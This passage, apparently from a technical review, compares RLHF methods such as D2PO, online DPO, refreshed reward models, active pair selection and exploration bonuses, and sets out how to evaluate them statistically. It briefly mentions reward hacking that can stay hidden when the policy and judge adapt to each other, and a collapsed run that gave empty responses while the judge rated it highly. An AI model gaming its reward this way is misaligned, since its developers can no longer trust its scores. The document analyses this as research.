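The policy trains on 64 silver labels for every 4 gold ones on Unique Nouns, and on 160 for every 5 on Contrastive Distillation. Silver labels account for most of the policy's updates, but they never train the reward model. The policy has already trained on the selected pairs with silver labels, so a gold label that disagrees with the silver one pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

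On the synthetic tasks, the updated reward model stayed more accurate than chance on the current policy's responses, and its accuracy sometimes improved during training. It was often more accurate than both the initial reward model and the policy's own implicit reward, so the policy could still learn from it. On chat, where the reward model Eurus supplied the gold labels, the updated model was more accurate than the static one early in training, but by a smaller margin than on the synthetic tasks.

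Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with online DPO using the same gold-label budgets. D2PO reached a higher final reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. It reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns but had no clear advantage on Math Expressions.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, D2PO needed 100 online labels instead of 300 to reach a reward of about 35. The paper attributes this result to Word Collector, but the highest possible reward there is 30, so the result probably comes from Unique Nouns.

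In the chat runs, which used 500 online labels from GPT-4, D2PO improved the gold reward more than online DPO did. It also did better in a second experiment with labels from Eurus. Singhal and colleagues describe this as initial evidence from small runs. On AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge, D2PO was ahead of online DPO with one source of gold labels and behind with the other. Singhal and colleagues suggest that their gold rewards don't measure quite the same thing as AlpacaEval. The chat results therefore show that D2PO optimises its gold source efficiently, but not that other judges would prefer its answers.

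### Does the judge have to be a separate reward model?

D2PO can take its silver labels from any model that can compare two responses. Singhal and colleagues tried three: the usual reward model, a separate DPO model trained only on the gold labels, and the policy itself, using its implicit reward. The reward model and the separate DPO model performed about equally well. When the policy supplied the labels, it did poorly on Word Collector and failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions.

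A policy that judges itself trains on its own silver labels, so its mistakes can reinforce one another. Separate judges avoid this because they learn only from gold labels. Contrastive Distillation was the only task where the policy did best when it judged itself. The gold reward on that task is a difference between two models' log-probabilities. This similarity to an implicit reward may have made the gold reward unusually easy for the policy to learn.

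Singhal and colleagues also tested how quickly each kind of judge adapts. They trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same initial labels, then on up to 50 more labels for responses from an early stage of D2PO training. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after those 50 labels, on other responses from the same stage and on responses from slightly later in training.

| Task | Responses | DPO model | Reward model |
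|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | Same stage | 56% → 56.5% | 60% → 62% |
| | Later | 56% → 56% | 57% → 60% |
| Contrastive Distillation | Same stage | 44% → 44% | 43% → 57% |
| | Later | 44% → 44% | 53% → 55% |
| Unique Nouns | Same stage | 54% → 54% | 48% → 56% |
| | Later | 41% → 41% | 48% → 56% |

The reward model adapted faster than the DPO model, whose accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the DPO model's updates were too small to matter, and a higher learning rate might have produced a different result. Each test set had 250 pairs, so differences of two or three points could be noise. Singhal and colleagues call the evidence initial and inconclusive.

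More recent methods update the reward model without new human labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy samples a group of responses to each prompt at every step, and the reward model trains on them with a self-supervised objective before it supplies new rewards. Such a method could be another arm in a comparison, since it needs no more human labels than a static reward model. However, a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes from earlier work that reward signals generated entirely by the model itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that human preferences are still necessary. It also warns that the policy and the judge can adapt to each other in ways that hide reward hacking rather than remove it.

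### Updating both models after every batch

Asghari and colleagues tested refreshed reward models with a much larger policy, a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, each with one label. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, this model computed the probability that a person would prefer each one, and the researchers drew the label at random using those probabilities.

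Of the four arms, only the offline one keeps its reward model fixed. The periodic arm retrains its reward model every 25,600 labels, while the online and information-directed arms update theirs every 64 labels. The information-directed arm also chooses which pairs to label.

The simulator then compared each policy's responses with the SFT model's on 1,000 new prompts. The three arms with refreshed reward models did much better than the offline arm. The information-directed arm did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched the result the offline arm reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes partly from choosing which pairs to label, so it overstates the effect of refreshing the reward model alone.

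The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE rather than PPO, with no value model and no clipped probability ratio. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update follows

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

together with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer $y$. The offline and periodic arms use a similar rule without $\epsilon$, so the type of policy update can't explain most of the differences between arms. The experiment doesn't show whether PPO or DPO would have gained as much from a refreshed reward model.

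The constant $\epsilon$ is the affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model estimates a 70% chance that $y$ is preferred to $y'$. Without the nudge, $y$ gets a signal of 0.2 and $y'$ gets −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an invented value, the signals become 0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes towards the better response more strongly than it pushes away from the worse one.

Without this small nudge, the online algorithm improved for a while and then got rapidly worse, even though its reward model kept receiving new labels. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the decline, but neither performed as well as the nudge.

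Asghari and colleagues don't explain why adding a positive constant to every signal works. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, the constant makes no difference on average, because it reinforces each response in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. But their policy samples each token from only the five most likely ones, so the constant moves probability towards those tokens and away from unlikely ones. This may stop the text from degenerating.

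### A stronger rival for online DPO

A win for online DPO with gold labels over PPO with a static reward model doesn't show that reward models are unnecessary, because only online DPO had labels on responses from later in training. In their D2PO experiments, Singhal and colleagues found that online DPO with gold labels did much better than online DPO with a static reward model on the synthetic tasks. But when they used the later labels to update a reward model, it produced better or faster results than gold labels alone on three of the four tasks.

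Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on the offline arm but wasn't competitive with the online arm that had a reward model. They don't specify which loss functions they tried, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a well-tuned online DPO. It is consistent with the D2PO results, though, and their policy was more than 70 times as large as the one used in most of D2PO's synthetic tasks.

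DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model, because its implicit reward is still estimated from limited labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO also describes DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for response length didn't solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

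Showing that online DPO makes reward models unnecessary requires comparing it with training that uses a reward model updated during training on the same number of gold labels, including labels on later responses. Online DPO could still be the better choice when the two perform about equally, as on Math Expressions, because it doesn't require a second model in memory or thousands of extra policy updates.

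## Choosing which pairs to label

Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, so a developer with a fixed label budget can't label most of them. If only online DPO is given informative pairs, readers can't tell how much of its lead comes from the selection of pairs and how much from labelling the current policy's responses.

The simplest remedy is to choose pairs at random in every arm. The alternative is to apply the same selection rule in every arm, including the offline one, to equally large pools of candidates. Many rules need reward estimates, which an offline arm lacks until its first labels arrive, but its pairs can be labeled in batches. In the 6,000-label design, which has 4,800 training labels, people could first label 1,200 random pairs, and a model fitted to those labels could then choose the other 3,600. All the responses would still come from the reference policy.

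### The main rules

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two approaches. One selects pairs with a clear winner, and the other selects cases where the preference is ambiguous. Both can use the estimated margin,

$$m(y,y') = |\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')|,$$

where $\hat r$ is a reward model's score or a DPO policy's implicit reward. A small-margin rule labels the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. A large-margin rule labels the pair with the clearest predicted difference, which should give a less noisy training signal.

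*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies the small-margin idea to DPO. When the policy is confident about a pair, its prediction becomes the label, and people label only the other pairs. This uses fewer gold labels but relies on silver labels from the policy, and such labels worked badly on three of the four synthetic tasks in the D2PO experiments.

Policy entropy selects prompts rather than pairs. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) estimates it from $N$ sampled responses:

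$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^n \mid x).$$

A high value means the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, prompts with long answers tend to score higher, even when people's preferences between those answers are easy to predict.

Ensemble disagreement uses several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. It labels the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference,

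$$V(y,y') = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th reward model. A prediction of 50% can mean that people are divided or that the model hasn't learned enough. If every model in the ensemble predicts 50%, the variance is zero and the rule looks elsewhere.

Information-matrix designs describe each pair by a vector $z$, the difference between the two responses' features. They add up what the labelled pairs have already tested in $M = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, and measure the remaining uncertainty about a new pair by

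$$w^2 = z^\top M^{-1} z.$$

The value $w^2$ is large when the two responses differ in ways that earlier labels seldom tested. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes two common designs for choosing pairs. D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the confidence region for the reward model's parameters, and G-optimal designs minimise the largest prediction variance. Always labelling the pair with the largest $w^2$ is a simple step-by-step version of D-optimal design.

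### One prompt with four responses

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the landlord dispute. A, B and C mention the unpaid deposit, and D doesn't. B also quotes a little of the lease, and C quotes it at length. Four reward models all score a summary higher for mentioning the deposit, but they score the quotations differently.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
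| 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

The next table scores the six pairs. The deposit feature is 1 or 0, and the feature for the amount of quotation takes the values 0, 0.2, 1 and 0. The diagonal entries of $M^{-1}$ are 0.25 and 2.25, which matches how much the four models disagree about each feature.

| Pair | Margin of the averages | Variance of predicted preference | $w^2$ |
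|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 0.075 | 2.25 |
| A, D | 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 0.057 | 1.44 |
| B, D | 2.8 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| C, D | 2.0 | 0.038 | 2.50 |

The small-margin rule picks A and B, which are nearly the same summary, so the model would learn little from the label. The large-margin rule picks A and D, for which all four models already predict the same winner. Ensemble disagreement picks A and C, because the models predict different winners. The information-matrix rule picks C and D, which differ in both features, although most of the models predict that C would win. Multiplying $w^2$ by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference, accounts for this and gives scores of 0.44 for A and C and 0.26 for C and D, so the rule then picks A and C too.

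Entropy gives one score per prompt, so it can't rank the six pairs formed by four summaries. If the summaries' log-probabilities are −40, −44, −70 and −46, the entropy estimate for the prompt is the negative of their mean, 50, and the prompt gets labels only if other prompts score lower.

Zhao and Jun subtract the estimated margin from the width of its confidence interval and label the pair with the largest result. Using $w$ as the width, this again selects A and C, with $1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$. They analyse a case with $d$ unrelated kinds of pair, one of which is nearly a tie, with a true margin of $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width alone needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to predict every winner, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. But a policy loses little reward by getting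 a near tie wrong, so it may not be worth using labels to settle one. Zhao and Jun leave open how their rule affects the final policy.

### Two online experiments with different results

Asghari and colleagues select pairs by ensemble disagreement. For each prompt, their policy writes sixteen responses, and they choose the pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks on a shared reward model. The online arm without this rule also samples sixteen responses but picks two at random. Selecting by variance gave higher win rates than selecting at random. The tenfold saving in labels comes from both this selection rule and refreshing the reward model.

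Random selection uses some labels on pairs of paraphrases, and one example suggests that the gain comes from avoiding this. The prompt asks whether a comment expresses positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a different rule in online DPO. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest policy entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit-reward margin for labeling.

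| | Asghari and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Greatest disagreement, within each prompt | Largest margin, from high-entropy prompts |
| What the labels train | A reward model, which then guides the policy | The policy, through DPO |
| Policy | Gemma, 9B | Four models, from 1.7B to 7B |
| Labels per run | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Judge | One large reward model, with labels drawn at random from its probabilities | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models |

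(The second label count assumes that 625 steps of 64 pairs used each pair four times.)

The paper reports 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three seeds for most or all of them. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. The results with GPT-5 judges were the most consistent. With these judges used for both training and evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the win rates against the SFT model were as follows:

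| Judge | Random pairs | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With active selection, the policy hardly improved on its starting point. The paper calls the method uncertainty-based, but its second stage picks the pairs about which the policy is most certain. This may explain the poor result, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, so labeling them may change the policy least. The result is therefore weak evidence against selecting by ensemble disagreement.

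Active selection did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one reward model as judge and by 12.4 with another. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. Results with random pairs varied widely between seeds because only some runs collapsed. In one collapsed run, all sixteen sampled responses were empty by step 500, while the win rate measured by the judge was above 70%.

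This protection didn't extend to UltraFeedback. With the Skywork reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost about 9.5 points whether pairs were chosen by active selection or at random. With DeBERTa, a weaker judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs.

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This 20-fold difference seems prohibitive when a program supplies the labels, but it matters much less when people do. At four minutes each, 64 human comparisons take more than four hours, so three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved even one label. However, active selection didn't reliably save any labels, which is a stronger objection than the extra computing time.

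The two experiments use nearly opposite selection rules, but they also differ in too many other ways to tell which difference matters most. Testing each rule with each training method would separate their effects.

### Selecting pairs for an offline arm

Han and colleagues derive a rule that needs no preference labels, so an offline arm can use it before annotation begins. For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the difference in implicit reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and let $M_D$ be the average of $gg^\top$ under a selection plan $D$. With enough labels, the DPO policy's shortfall from the best value of the KL-penalised objective is at most of order

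$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,M_D^{-1}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $I$, the policy's Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction in parameter space changes the policy's output. (The full result uses a generalised inverse.) A lower bound has the same form, so halving the trace is worth roughly as much as doubling the labels. The best plan depends on the unknown optimal policy. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy, which they prove works well if the two are close.

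In simulations with 16 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, their rule reduced the shortfall by 4–44% relative to one existing design and by 58–61% relative to a single-batch version of another. Sampling responses in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities, which is how an offline arm usually gets its pairs, did badly because it kept comparing the few responses that were already likely under that policy.

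They also tested the rule on language models. When GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 labelled pairs, selection improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, both when choosing among 1,000 prompts and when choosing two of eight responses. On HH-RLHF, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy won more comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 when it trained on the selected pairs. The baselines were weak, since they used the first 175 comparisons or arbitrary pairs. The HH-RLHF budgets were also 50% and 60% of the pool, so the competing training sets probably shared many pairs. Even so, offline training can benefit from selection, and using selection only for online training would make online training look better than it is.

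In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty open models wrote the candidate responses, and a large language model judged them. The team trained an 8B policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows six of the rules. Gains are relative to the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column uses RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

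| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible preferences | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all thirty | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | Highest and lowest in random draws of plausible rewards | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
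| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DeltaQwen produced the strongest DPO policy but the worst reward model. It always treats the larger model's response as better, so it needs no judgements. Its reward model did much worse than one trained on random pairs, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity, since every pair comes from the same two models. InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty, tied for the smallest DPO gain of the nine rules. For reward modelling, it beat random pairs by 0.019, just under the paper's 0.02 threshold for significance.

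Choosing pairs with large gaps helped DPO here but not in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, probably partly because thirty models of very different quality produce larger real gaps than samples from one policy. The preferred responses also often come from models stronger than the policy, so the policy can learn from better text than its own. Finally, the gap is estimated here with a reward model trained on the judge's labels, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the policy's implicit reward.

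The best rule for choosing pairs also depends on the loss. DeltaQwen did much worse with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, while random pairs did surprisingly well with IPO and SimPO on large datasets. Much of DeltaQwen's gain with DPO came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

Given these results, using the same selection rule in every arm may not make the comparison fair. Pairs chosen to suit DPO could weaken PPO's reward model and put PPO at a disadvantage. Random selection is therefore the safer default when the goal is to explain why one method wins. A developer who only wants the best policy can use whichever rule suits each arm, as long as the budget counts every response judged. MaxMin, for example, uses fifteen times as many judgements as random selection to produce the same number of pairs.

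### Exploration bonuses

A selection rule can choose only among responses the policy has written. If the reference policy almost never writes the best response, online DPO may never get a label on it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a case with two possible responses. For some reference policies, online DPO has a constant chance of staying well below the optimum throughout its first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one label per round. This is about 6 labels at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

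Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. In each round, people compare one response $y_i$ from the current policy with one response $\tilde y_i$ from the reference policy, and the next policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ here sums the loss over all pairs so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second term lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical responses, which leaves more for unusual ones. If an unusual response turns out to be bad, its label corrects the policy.

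XPO's error bound after $T$ labels contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}/\sqrt{T}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy therefore grows like $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Raising $R_{\max}$ by 1 multiplies that number by about 55.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to lopsided comparisons. For small errors,

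$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in predicted preference}}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability that the first response wins. When the rewards differ by 1, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.20. When they differ by 6, it is about 0.0025, so the same error in the predicted preference hides an error in reward that is 80 times as large. Once the policy is much better than the reference policy, it wins nearly every comparison with it, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best.

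SE-POPO trains the policy against a fixed opponent for a while, then makes the resulting policy the next opponent, which keeps the comparisons closer. It also changes the bonus to favour policies that might have a high probability of beating the opponent, rather than policies that might have a high reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of labels then grows like $R_{\max}^7$, so increasing the range from 10 to 11 roughly doubles it instead of multiplying it by 55.

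The measured gains are much smaller than the theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with a reward model as judge.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average length in characters or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

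The three methods' scores differ by less than one point under the judge used in training, and the table has no error bars. The gap is wider on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. Both bonuses also made responses slightly longer.

A separate test without bonuses supports the argument about opponents. After three rounds of DPO, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses in each pair came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. The average rewards reported for that round rank the two options in the opposite order, but the paper's text and main results suggest that the two entries were swapped. An online arm that always compares new responses with the reference policy's may therefore understate what online labelling can achieve.

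## Measuring the result

Researchers usually judge a policy by its gold reward or by its win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold source prefers the policy's response to the SFT model's. With either measure, the ranking of the methods can change with the budget, the checkpoint and the judge.

### What to plot

The main plot should show gold reward or win rate as a function of the total number of gold labels, at several budgets. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, offline and online DPO performed about equally at 100 labels, but online DPO was well ahead by 500. A ranking can also reverse as the budget grows. An arm that refreshes its reward model might trail at 1,000 labels because its first reward model was trained on only a few hundred, but lead at 10,000. Asghari and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scale for the label axis, since a linear one hides differences in how quickly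 the curves rise.

Each point on the curve should ideally come from a run planned for that number of labels. A run planned for 10,000 labels may still have a high learning rate after its first 1,000, in which case its result at that point would understate what the method could do with a budget of 1,000. Points from a single run also share the same random variation, so a smooth curve doesn't mean that another run would follow it.

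The choice of checkpoint matters too. Here are invented win rates for two arms with the same label budget:

| Updates | PPO with a static reward model | Online DPO with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 56% |
| 400 | 66% | 59% |
| 600 | 61% | 62% |
| 800 | 54% | 63% |

Online DPO wins by 9 points at the final checkpoint, but PPO wins by 3 when each method is scored at its best checkpoint. Using the final checkpoint penalises PPO for over-optimisation that a developer might have caught, while using the best checkpoint assumes that the developer could identify it without extra gold labels. A fair comparison fixes the selection rule in advance, counts the gold labels used for selection, and reports scores across all checkpoints.

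A second plot should show the same gold measure against KL divergence from the SFT policy, with one point per checkpoint. Tang and colleagues plotted their results this way and found that online training did better at equal divergence. If the points from two arms lie on a single curve, the arm with the higher win rate may only have moved further from the SFT policy, and a different $\beta$ or a longer run might remove the difference. Because the divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, longer responses can make an arm appear to have moved further than it has.

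### Two readings of the same curve

On a plot of win rate against number of labels, the vertical gap between two curves shows how much better one method does with the same number of labels, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget needs. The horizontal gap shows how many fewer labels that method needs to reach the same win rate, which a developer needs to know when deciding how many labels to buy.

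The horizontal gap can be enormous when the vertical one is small. Asghari and colleagues fitted their curves with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which it equals 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly it rises. The shortfall from a perfect win rate is $0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, so multiplying the labels by $k$ multiplies the shortfall by $k^{-b}$. Cutting the shortfall by 5% therefore takes

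$$k = 0.95^{-1/b}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.7 times at $b = 0.1$ and 13 times at $b = 0.02$. For a policy with a win rate of 70%, the improvement is only 1.5 points in both cases.

Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving, with the information-directed arm matching the offline arm's 200,000 labels using only 20,000. They extend the fitted curves to project that one million labels would match one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The gain can grow that much only if the information-directed arm's $b$ is about 2.2 times the offline arm's, because its labels grow 50-fold while the offline arm's grow 5,000-fold.

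The paper doesn't give the fitted values, so the next table uses invented ones. It assumes both arms have a 70% win rate at the point where they match, and that the information-directed arm has $b = 0.109$, which gives it a win rate of about 80% at one million labels.

| Offline arm's $b$ | Its win rate at 20,000 labels | Labels it needs to reach 80% | Projected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 67.1% | 8.4 billion | 8,400-fold |
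| 0.05 | 66.3% | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 0.06 | 65.6% | 240 million | 240-fold |

Changing a single measured win rate by less than one point changes the projected gain from 1,000-fold to 240-fold or 8,400-fold. In the middle row, the offline arm would reach a win rate of about 72% with one million labels, so the 1,000-fold gain corresponds to a difference of 8 points when both arms have the same number of labels.

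The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If the offline arm levelled off at 75%, no number of labels would raise it further. Offline DPO in the protein experiment hardly improved with more labels, so there is no useful estimate of how many it needed to match online DPO. The tenfold gain is much better supported than the 1,000-fold one because it lies within the range that Asghari and colleagues tested. The 1,000-fold projection requires an offline dataset 5,000 times larger than their largest.

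### How many prompts a test needs

A win rate measured on a sample of prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n_{\text{test}}}},$$

which is about 1.6 points for a win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either side. Small tests are much worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500. With 36 samples, the standard error is about 8 points.

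Comparing two arms adds the errors of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

prompts if the two tests are independent. For a 3-point difference, that is about 4,400 each. With 1,000 each, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is about 6 points. The gap of 0.9 points between iterative DPO and SE-POPO on held-out prompts would take about 38,000 prompts per arm to establish.

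Using the same prompts for both arms is more efficient, because some prompts are easy for both policies to win and others are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two scores on each prompt. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two arms' scores on a prompt. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of prompts needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a saving of about this size across many benchmarks and pairs of models. Those benchmarks mostly have right answers, so a developer should estimate the correlation for win rates from a small pilot.

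Another option is to have the judge compare the two arms' responses directly.

| Test | Judgements needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| Each arm against the SFT model, on different prompts | 8,700 |
| Each arm against the SFT model, on the same prompts (correlation 0.5) | 4,400 |
| One arm against the other | 2,200 |

Comparing two arms directly is especially useful when both easily beat the SFT model. If the Bradley–Terry model described comparisons between policies, an arm with a 93% win rate against the SFT model would beat an arm with a 90% win rate about 60% of the time. Win rates against the SFT model are still better for plotting several arms and budgets on one scale.

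Simulated judges can reduce the variance further because they can output probabilities instead of just wins and losses. Miller shows that if these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging them cuts the variance by two-thirds, which lowers the standard error on 1,000 prompts from 1.6 points to 0.9. Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps, but less than adding prompts. In Miller's example, sampling two responses per prompt cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of prompts halves it. When people do the judging, it is therefore better to use each judgement on a new prompt if one is available.

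These formulas treat prompts as independent, but several questions about one document, or several judges for one pair, provide less information than the same number of independent judgements. Miller reports that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

Selecting the best checkpoint introduces a different error. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. Asghari and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing checkpoints on one set of 1,000 prompts and measuring their win rates on another.

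More arms also create more chances for a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons. Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 15, which raises the number of prompts needed by about 80%. Naming two or three comparisons in advance requires a much smaller increase.

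### Variation between training runs

Evaluating on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how good one trained policy is, but not of how good the next run of the same method would be. Training runs differ because the random seed changes the order of the data and the responses that the policy samples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Online arms may vary more, since an early difference between runs changes which responses people label later.

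If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about eight runs per method, even with unlimited test prompts. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about 45.

Three runs are too few to measure well how much scores vary between runs, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the estimate to six times the estimate. Li reports a standard deviation for DPO of 0.61 points across three runs and 2.27 across another five, with the same model size and test. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

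An average can also hide a failed run. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a Llama policy trained for harmlessness on random pairs had an average win rate of 73.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would give those figures. Plotting every run makes a failed run visible and lets a developer weigh a higher typical result against the risk of collapse.

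Three runs of each method can be enough when the gap is large and consistent. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points over a rival method on three seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.64 to 4.65 for the average gain. The paper pairs runs by seed, which makes the interval about twice as wide as it would be if the runs were treated as separate samples. Sharing a seed doesn't make the scores of two different algorithms rise and fall together. Pairing is more likely to help when two runs share something substantial, such as their initial labels.

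### Where the gold labels come from

Almost everything above is easier with a simulator. The common gold sources differ in how closely they resemble the people a developer wants to please.

| Gold source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | Exact, free and repeatable | The task may have little in common with human preferences |
| Large reward model | Can label any response, with realistic random noise | Has one fixed set of preferences, which the policy can exploit |
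| Language-model judge | Can follow written criteria | Results depend on the model and the wording of the prompt |
| People | Their preferences are usually the real target | Slow, expensive and inconsistent |

Programmed rewards suit questions about mechanisms, such as whether a static reward model becomes less accurate during training, but they are of little use for estimating how many human labels a chat model needs. A large reward model is a better substitute for human labelers for that purpose. Asghari and colleagues chose one much larger than their policy because its choices would be more complex, and they expected this to make their results more likely to apply to people.

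### What simulated annotators leave out

Simulators usually reduce human inconsistency to one adjustable setting. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model scores two texts, and a "rationality" parameter sets how reliably the simulated annotator picks the one with the higher score. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the annotator nearly always picks the higher-scoring text. These errors average out as labels accumulate, but many human errors don't.

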